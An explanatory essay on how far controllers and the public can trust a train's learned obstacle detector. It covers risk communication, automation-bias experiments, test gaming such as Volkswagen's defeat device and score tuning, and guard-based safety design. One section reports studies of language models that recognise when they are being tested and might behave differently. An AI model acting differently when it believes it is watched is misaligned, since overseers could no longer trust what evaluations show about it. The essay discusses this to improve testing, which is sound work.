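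Small probabilities are especially hard to convey. He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 on a seven-point scale and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1. Comparing the risks to drawing a red ball from a jar lowered both ratings by a point and left the gap unchanged. In another study, people who were good with numbers could distinguish levels of risk on a chart, but others could do so only after the researchers added the equivalent number of cigarettes per day to it.

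Controllers who read that the detector succeeds 99.9% of the time in clear weather and 98% in heavy rain may likewise see two very good scores. Reporting these rates as "1 miss in 1,000" and "20 misses in 1,000" makes the difference more obvious, though these studies do not show that the wording would change what controllers do. An instruction to check the video in heavy rain would depend less on how well controllers judge probabilities.

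### A confidence score for each case

A display could also show how confident the algorithm is in each output, which might help controllers who cannot see the weather on the line. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added such scores to the speed-dating task, with 1,224 participants. Some saw only scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the rest saw only scores between 0.8 and 1.

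Among people whose model was right 55% of the time in the first half, those who saw high confidence scores thought its predictions were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct. But they did not reliably follow the model more often or report more trust in it. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% changed their belief that its predictions were correct by only 2.7 points, but increased by 5.5 points the share of disagreements in which they switched to the model's prediction. Once people had seen how often the model was right, its observed accuracy had a larger effect than its confidence on every measure except this belief.

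This is weaker evidence against confidence scores than it seems, because each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the comparison does not show how someone reacts when the score drops. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier study in which people trusted a model more on cases where its confidence was higher. Participants also had some reason to ignore the scores, since confidence was significantly correlated with accuracy on the 40 tasks for only one of the four models. Before showing controllers a score, the railway should check that it falls when the detector is more likely to miss something.

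### Showing people how a system fails

A report can show examples of failure as well as figures. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI system that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. The fullest introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the result greatly even though the skin was the same. In effect, it showed prospective users the results of a contrastive stress test. Participants then rated their trust in the system's prediction in each of 15 cases, and the researchers compared these ratings with the system's actual performance.

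Only this introduction improved trust calibration at all reliably compared with one without examples, and only in ratings of individual cases. In those ratings, the difference was significant for just three of the six performance measures. A general trust questionnaire showed no effect once the researchers controlled for prior differences, such as people's general willingness to trust AI. A railway that relied on such a questionnaire might wrongly conclude that its warnings had no effect.

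Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Part of that result may come from how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the system's performance on the cases that person saw. Someone who rated every prediction at 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on a set where the system scored 70% and badly calibrated on one where it scored 50%, without having noticed any difference. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction added about 3%. For the trust ratings, the figures were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

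The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not learn which predictions were correct. Controllers who work through recorded examples should therefore find out after each one whether the detector was right.

Reports also need to separate types of error. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images with an aid that was right 83% of the time. In one setting, the aid missed 11 of 50 mines and raised false alarms on 6 of 50 images without a mine. In the other, it missed 5 mines and raised 12 false alarms. A report giving only the 83% would not show that the aid missed more than twice as many mines in one setting as in the other.

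The researchers told half the participants the aid's false-alarm rate. These participants trusted the aid more than the others did in both settings. Their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same across the two settings, while the uninformed participants reported mines more readily in the setting where the aid did. But knowing the rate did not significantly improve detection. Disclosure may therefore reassure people even when the figure is unfavourable, so if trust rises after a railway publishes its test results, the railway should not assume that controllers have absorbed them.

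### Experiencing missed alarms

Rehearsing failures affects what people do as well as what they believe. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared people who had experienced an aid's failures with people who had only heard that it might fail. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one of them. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to display readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

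The researchers warned all participants that the aid might fail and told them to check it. In training, half of the participants used an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. For the other half, the aid handled all ten correctly. The main session lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

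The experiment measured omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine has raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows incorrect advice from the machine. Complacency, meaning too little checking, can contribute to both.

| Measure | Experienced missed alarms in training | Only heard about them |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for readings per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
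| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |

The groups were small (18% and 80% are about 2 people in 11 and 8 in 10), but the difference in the first row of errors is statistically significant. The group that had only heard about missed alarms nearly caught up after experiencing one, but on the railway that first experience could be a collision.

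Training with missed alarms did not make people less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed it, split almost evenly between the groups. Both groups had checked about 60% of the readings needed to verify earlier diagnoses. The people who spotted the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% on average, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. In Lee and See's terms, both results show high functional specificity, because people learned to distrust the function that had failed without distrusting the rest. Such specificity is usually desirable, but rehearsing one failure does not make people cautious in general. Bahner and colleagues recommend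 that training cover the possible failures of every automated function.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

A review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), seems to contradict these results. It concludes that automation bias, which can lead to both kinds of error, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also took part in the spacecraft experiment, so ignorance of such findings is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

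The evidence on instructions is consistent. Everyone in the experiment was warned, but most of those who received only the warning missed the first fault that had no alarm. Much of the conflict over training depends on what "prevent" means. Rehearsal greatly reduced omission errors, but almost one person in five still made one, and commission errors were as common as before.

Rehearsing wrong diagnoses may reduce commission errors too. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students work with a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis near the start. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had received one earlier followed it, compared with 9 of the other 44.

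The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. In the groups that worked with the aid for longest, trust fell sharply after the failure but recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. People who had experienced the failure still went on checking 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others. A trust questionnaire at the end of the session would therefore not have shown this lasting change in behaviour.

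It is less certain whether the benefit lasts. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 people who had earlier experienced a failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, 2 people with that experience and 3 without it followed the wrong one. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and the groups are too small to show that the protection fades. But they provide very little evidence that it lasts through two hours of good performance, and the railway would need it to last for months.

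More checking would not prevent every error either. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not checked every necessary reading. Four had displayed them all but could not correctly report what they showed, and one knew that they contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway. If the railway required controllers to open the video before accepting a "track clear" message, its records could show full compliance even if some controllers had not taken in what they saw.

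Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A controller responsible for 40 trains has many competing tasks. Rehearsal is still worth doing as a way to reduce errors, but the railway should also reduce the controllers' workload.

### A report that controllers could use

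A useful report would begin with the versions of the detector and camera software, the dates of the trials and the highest speed tested. Controllers and their managers could then see whether the results still applied after an update. The report would give results for each condition instead of one overall score. The table shows an invented example, with ranges at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Misses in trials | Likely misses per 1,000 obstacles | What the controller should do |
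|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 5 in 5,000 | 0.3 to 2.3 | Respond to alarms as usual |
| Heavy rain | 10 in 500 | 10 to 36 | Confirm that the train has slowed, and check the video and radar |
| Wet snow on the lens | Not tested | Unknown | Treat the detector as out of service |

The ranges show how much the trials leave uncertain, and the last row shows where there is no evidence. An overall success rate of 99.8% would hide both. The report should list false alarms separately. It should also describe the dummies and the stretches of track used in the trials, so that staff can judge how closely the trials resemble conditions on their own line. This follows Yin and colleagues' suggestion that users should see a summary of the data behind an accuracy figure.

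The last column depends on the equipment in the control centre. Telling controllers to check the radar is useless if their screens show only the detector's conclusion. In the spacecraft experiment, participants could catch the aid's mistakes because they had independent access to the readings.

The experiments on reports used laypeople, most of whom worked on low-stakes tasks for less than an hour, and none of the experiments tested a report like this one. The railway should therefore test the report on some of its own controllers, using recorded scenes in different weather.

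### Rehearsing the detector's failures

Instructors could train controllers with recordings from the stress tests, such as a branch that the detector missed in heavy rain, a "track clear" message based on a frozen picture, and a storm in which the monitor failed to slow the train. Because people's caution is specific to the function that failed, each of these failures needs its own exercise. If a new version of the detector performs better in rain but worse in low sun, the exercises have to change, or controllers will be watching for the old version's mistakes.

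Rehearsal could greatly reduce the number of missed obstacles. Suppose the detector misses 1 obstacle in 50 in heavy rain, and controllers overlook those misses as often as the students overlooked the first fault without an alarm. Controller and detector together would miss 1 obstacle in 63 with only a warning and 1 in 275 after rehearsal. Students watching a simulated spacecraft are a poor guide to the exact rates for controllers, but even a much smaller improvement could justify a few hours of training.

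Rehearsal can also distort trust, because failures have to be far more common in training than in service. At the real miss rate in heavy rain, 20 per 1,000, an instructor would need to stage about 50 encounters to show one miss. If the instructor instead stages 20 encounters and the detector misses four, the miss rate is 200 per 1,000, ten times the real one. A controller who took this rate literally would distrust the detector in rain as much as controller B does. Controllers should therefore get the report with the exercise, so that they learn the true rates as well as practise checking.

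The railway can test whether the training has lasted by staging an unannounced miss in a simulator session some months later. If 30 controllers took part, about 24 would overlook the miss at the rate for students who had only been warned, and about five at the rate for those who had experienced failures. That difference would be obvious, but the railway could not tell whether an improved course had reduced the number from five to three, because chance could easily produce that change.

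Premise 5 is therefore weak if it means that people will adjust their trust to match published test results. Reports do change trust, but coarsely, and the change often doesn't help people tell right advice from wrong. The premise is more credible for failures that controllers have recently rehearsed and can check on their own screens. For any other failure, the railway should assume, until a simulator test shows otherwise, that controllers will accept a "track clear" message.

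## Performing to the test, and designs that need less trust

Every estimate for the train so far has relied on premise 6, that the system behaves in tests as it does in service. Suppose the detector misses 1 obstacle in 50 on a wet test track but 1 in 10 on a wet branch line. The track trials would then give high confidence in a miss rate that is five times too low, and controllers who had learned that rate would be too relaxed in the rain.

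### Cars that passed year after year

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of machines that behaved differently under test. The United States limits how much nitrogen oxides a new car may emit, and manufacturers show compliance by running the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving pattern. Volkswagen admitted in a January 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that its engineers had written software to recognise this pattern. The emissions controls worked well enough to pass the test, but the software made them much less effective on the road, where emissions were sometimes 35 times the limit.

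Volkswagen obtained certificates for these cars every year, starting with the 2009 models, so repeating the test did not reveal the deception, and the company had time to improve it. In 2012 some cars developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software check the angle of the steering wheel as well, because nobody turns the wheel during a laboratory test. Volkswagen added this check to existing cars during maintenance and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

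Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, exposed the gap by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel vehicles and driving them on a variety of routes. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year while it hid the cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected vehicles at about 590,000.

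### Good scores without cheating

A supplier can produce a misleading score without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose the railway tests every new version of its detector on the same 500 recorded encounters in heavy rain. The supplier trains 20 versions, all with a true miss rate of 1 obstacle in 50, and submits the one with the best score. Each version misses 10 of the 500 on average, but if their misses are independent, the best of the 20 will miss only about 5. That version looks twice as good as it is, and would miss about 10 of 500 new encounters.

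Leakage has a similar effect. Test material leaks when it gets into the training data, so the detector is trained on the same pictures that are supposed to test it. If half of the 500 encounters leaked and the detector never missed an obstacle in that half, it would miss about 5 in total, even if it was no better in service. Leakage can easily happen by accident. Engineers who see the detector miss a branch have good reason to add that picture to the training data, but it is a mistake to use the same picture in next year's test and count it as a success.

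Repeating one fixed test makes both problems worse. Each round gives the supplier more scores to choose from, more failures to train on and more staff who know what the test contains. Scores will then tend to rise from year to year, which would persuade people to trust the detector more even if its miss rate in service had not changed.

Trials on a real track have the same weakness. If the railway always puts the same dummy in the same place, and engineers train the detector on recordings of the trials, the detector may end up responding to that dummy or to the pattern of stones around it. It would then do better in tests than in service, even though nobody had programmed it to recognise a test.

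### Language models that recognise tests

Some large language models can tell tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of a set of records of conversations and computing tasks came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

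The study measured what models can do when asked, so it does not show how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. If a model acted on it, the test result could be wrong in either direction. The model might behave better than usual because it expected to be checked, or worse because it expected its actions to have no real consequences.

The train's detector only looks for obstacles in pictures, so there is little reason to expect it to recognize a test. The finding is more relevant to robots and other systems that a language model directs. More realistic tests would help, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that the task itself may reveal that it is a test, because many of the dangerous situations evaluators want to examine hardly ever arise in current use. If the same tasks did arise in service, the model would suspect a test there too,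 so the test could still be representative.

Developers can also look for signs of a mismatch. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with ordinary use by how often a model's output states that the model is being tested. The rates were similar, except in evaluations where users tried to bypass the model's safeguards. This is only partly reassuring because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

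### Unseen tests, outside assessors and service records

The most direct remedy for tuning and leakage is a test that the developers have not seen. The railway could keep a procedure for generating encounters instead of a fixed list. The procedure would specify how many encounters to stage at each level of rainfall and how to choose the obstacles and locations at random. The railway would stage new encounters for each assessment and give the recordings to the engineers afterwards. A supplier could still tune the detector to the procedure, but if the procedure matched conditions in service, this would improve the detector. The National Academies similarly want a committee of experts to update and randomise test scenarios regularly, partly so that developers do not design systems to succeed only in specific cases.

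Unseen tests are expensive because each set is unseen only once, so the railway has to pay for 500 new encounters for every test. They also make versions harder to compare, since one set may be more difficult than another. The railway therefore needs a fixed set to check whether an update has made the detector worse, but it should not use that set to estimate reliability. New encounters on the same test track will share its scenery, so some should take place elsewhere.

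Independent assessors help only if they control the test. The American regulators were independent of Volkswagen, but they used a procedure that the company knew in detail. The university's researchers measured emissions in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the safety of computer systems, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that in established safety engineering, the required separation between developers and the people who check their work depends on how critical the system is. But outsiders know less about the product. Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), describes how the US aviation regulator designates representatives within the industry, on the argument that only people who work on a product know enough to anticipate its hazards. Bloomfield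 and Rushby consider this plainly vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and cite the scandal over flight-control software in Boeing's 737 MAX. They add that the regulator has since strengthened the arrangement and that it has otherwise worked well.

The railway could ask the supplier's engineers where they expect the detector to be weak, and have an outside assessor choose the test encounters and count the misses.

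Premise 6 also needs a direct comparison between tests and service. With only ten obstacles a year, the railway cannot compare miss rates, but it can compare more frequent events. For example, it could record how far away the detector first reports maintenance equipment whose position is known. If that distance is 500 metres on the test track but 350 metres on the ordinary line in the same weather, the track results do not apply to the line. The railway could also follow the university's example and run an empty train on the ordinary line, past dummies whose locations the supplier does not know.

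OpenAI has published a comparison of this kind for language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave in various ways, then checked the predictions against its behaviour after release. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen to be difficult. Difficult prompts resemble a stress test, so this result supports using one test to find failures and another to forecast how common they will be.

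The forecasts also had large errors. One kind of misbehaviour occurred in 35.2 cases per 100,000 rather than the predicted 1.7, apparently because the simulation did not fully reproduce the real environment. For the newest model in the study, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

The railway could replay last year's camera recordings through a new detector in much the same way. This would be an easy way to check for false alarms, but the recordings would contain too few obstacles to measure how often the detector misses one. Other service records arrive only after passengers have been exposed to the risk, so the railway can use them to correct a test result but not to replace the test.

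### An argument for relying less on the algorithm

Even honest tests on unseen encounters would not satisfy Bloomfield and Rushby for the most critical uses. Their argument has the following steps.

1. Critical systems, such as those that control an airliner, must fail extremely rarely.
2. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such low rates, because it would take far too long.
3. For conventional systems, engineers fill the gap by understanding the design well enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults.
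4. Nobody understands the inner workings of a learned component well enough to have that confidence in it.
5. Engineers can, however, build simpler components that they do understand, and use them to check the learned component and override it when necessary.

They conclude that designers should trust learned components as little as possible and make safety depend on the simpler ones, which they call guards.

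An example shows how much the third step contributes. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, then by Bloomfield and Rushby's account n hours without failure are grounds to expect another 10n. Suppose a new aircraft type will fly 10⁵ hours in its first year. Testing for 10⁴ hours without failure would then be enough to begin service, and each year without a failure would help to justify the next. Without the initial confidence, engineers would have only Littlewood and Strigini's even chance of another n hours without failure.

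Bloomfield and Rushby recommend arranging guards in layers, an approach called defence in depth. In a nuclear power station, one system controls the plant during normal operation, a second intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a third shuts the reactor down. The shutdown system guarantees safety, so engineers need the strongest evidence for it. The second layer makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, rarer.

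The argument works best when a guard can measure the danger by conventional means. For instance, if an unmanned aircraft has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and turn it back, whatever the AI pilot commands.

The first two steps are weaker for the train than for an airliner, because the detector has to act so rarely that about 1,500 staged encounters could be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing may be enough where a system needs only modest assurance, but they point out that the usual ways of testing AI systems are not statistically valid.

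### Why perception is hard to guard

Testers can reply that a guard needs information about its surroundings, and for many functions only a learned component can provide it. If the train's guard relied on the detector's output to monitor the track, the guard would also miss any obstacle that the detector missed.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede this point and give an example. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so never established where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same software to check the car's planned movements would also have lacked this information.

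A guard with its own simple sensors, such as automatic emergency braking in cars, avoids this problem but can do less. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Braking is also only one response, whereas a study of human drivers' accidents sorted the accidents into 37 categories.

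A train is harder to guard than a car in one way, because it cannot stop at the last moment. Suppose the railway adds a conventional radar that reliably finds obstacles up to 200 metres away. From 100 km/h the train needs about 480 metres to stop, so it would still hit the obstacle at more than 75 km/h. The radar could prevent a collision without the detector's help only if the train travelled at no more than about 64 km/h. The railway would then need to trust the detector less, but every journey would take longer. It could instead fence the line so that fewer obstacles reach the track. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own route so that it does not need to recognise other traffic.

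Guards also need testing. Engineers may be able to prove that the guard's software applies the brakes whenever the radar receives an echo above a certain strength. They cannot prove from the code that a wet branch will produce such an echo, so they would have to test the guard in the rain. They would also need to count false alarms, such as those from metal signs.

### Informing the public without asking for its trust

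In a 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical systems, the National Academies declined to "advocate for the public to broadly trust" such systems. They defined building public trust as keeping people informed of the risks and benefits.

The report's proposals mostly call for more evidence and openness. Manufacturers should demonstrate that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving investigators to find out after an accident. Operators should report crashes and near misses caused by a system misreading its surroundings. An independent, publicly funded body should analyse these reports and regularly publish safety results, as already happens with car crash tests. Systems should also have built-in monitoring, and auditors should re-evaluate them periodically. Public education should cover the limits of machine learning as well as its benefits, so that people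 do not become overconfident.

The report is not entirely consistent, since it also says published test results should help increase public trust. But the proposals suit passengers better than an appeal for trust would. Passengers can learn whether someone independent has measured the detector's miss rate in heavy rain and whether the railway acted on the result, although they cannot judge the miss rate themselves.

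### Where testing and guarding meet

The practical disagreement is over how much a learned component's test record should count in the case for safety. If the detector found 1,500 staged obstacles in a row, a railway that relied on testing might let the train run at 100 km/h with the detector as its only protection. Bloomfield and Rushby would take the same result as a reason to expect that the guard will rarely have to act, but would still want the train to stay within the guard's range.

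They describe the two positions as ends of a spectrum and say that systems which depend on learned perception need both. Practitioners also differ in the neighbouring field of software engineering. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about AI in that field and identified four ways organisations establish trust. One relies on statistics and another on containment, which limits what the AI can affect. Bosch and colleagues argue that the right arrangement depends on the organisation's field and how much authority it gives the AI.

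Guards can make testing practical where it would otherwise be impractical. Suppose the railway wants to miss no more than 1 obstacle in 50,000. With the detector alone, supporting that claim would take about 150,000 encounters without a miss. If the train stays below 64 km/h and the radar catches 99% of the obstacles the detector misses, the detector can miss as many as 1 in 500. Supporting that rate would take about 1,500 encounters without a miss, and supporting the radar's 99% would take another 299.

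The 299 must be obstacles that the detector has missed, because the same obstacles may be difficult for both the detector and the radar. A small wet branch might be hard to see and also return a weak echo. At a miss rate of 1 in 50, the railway would have to stage about 15,000 encounters in heavy rain before the detector had missed 299 obstacles. Restaging failures that earlier stress tests had found, and checking whether the radar catches them, would be much quicker. The resulting rate would apply only to those failures and not to the natural mix, so it could not fully support the 99%. But the tests would show which obstacles both systems miss, and the railway could then lower the speed limit or add another sensor where those obstacles are likely.
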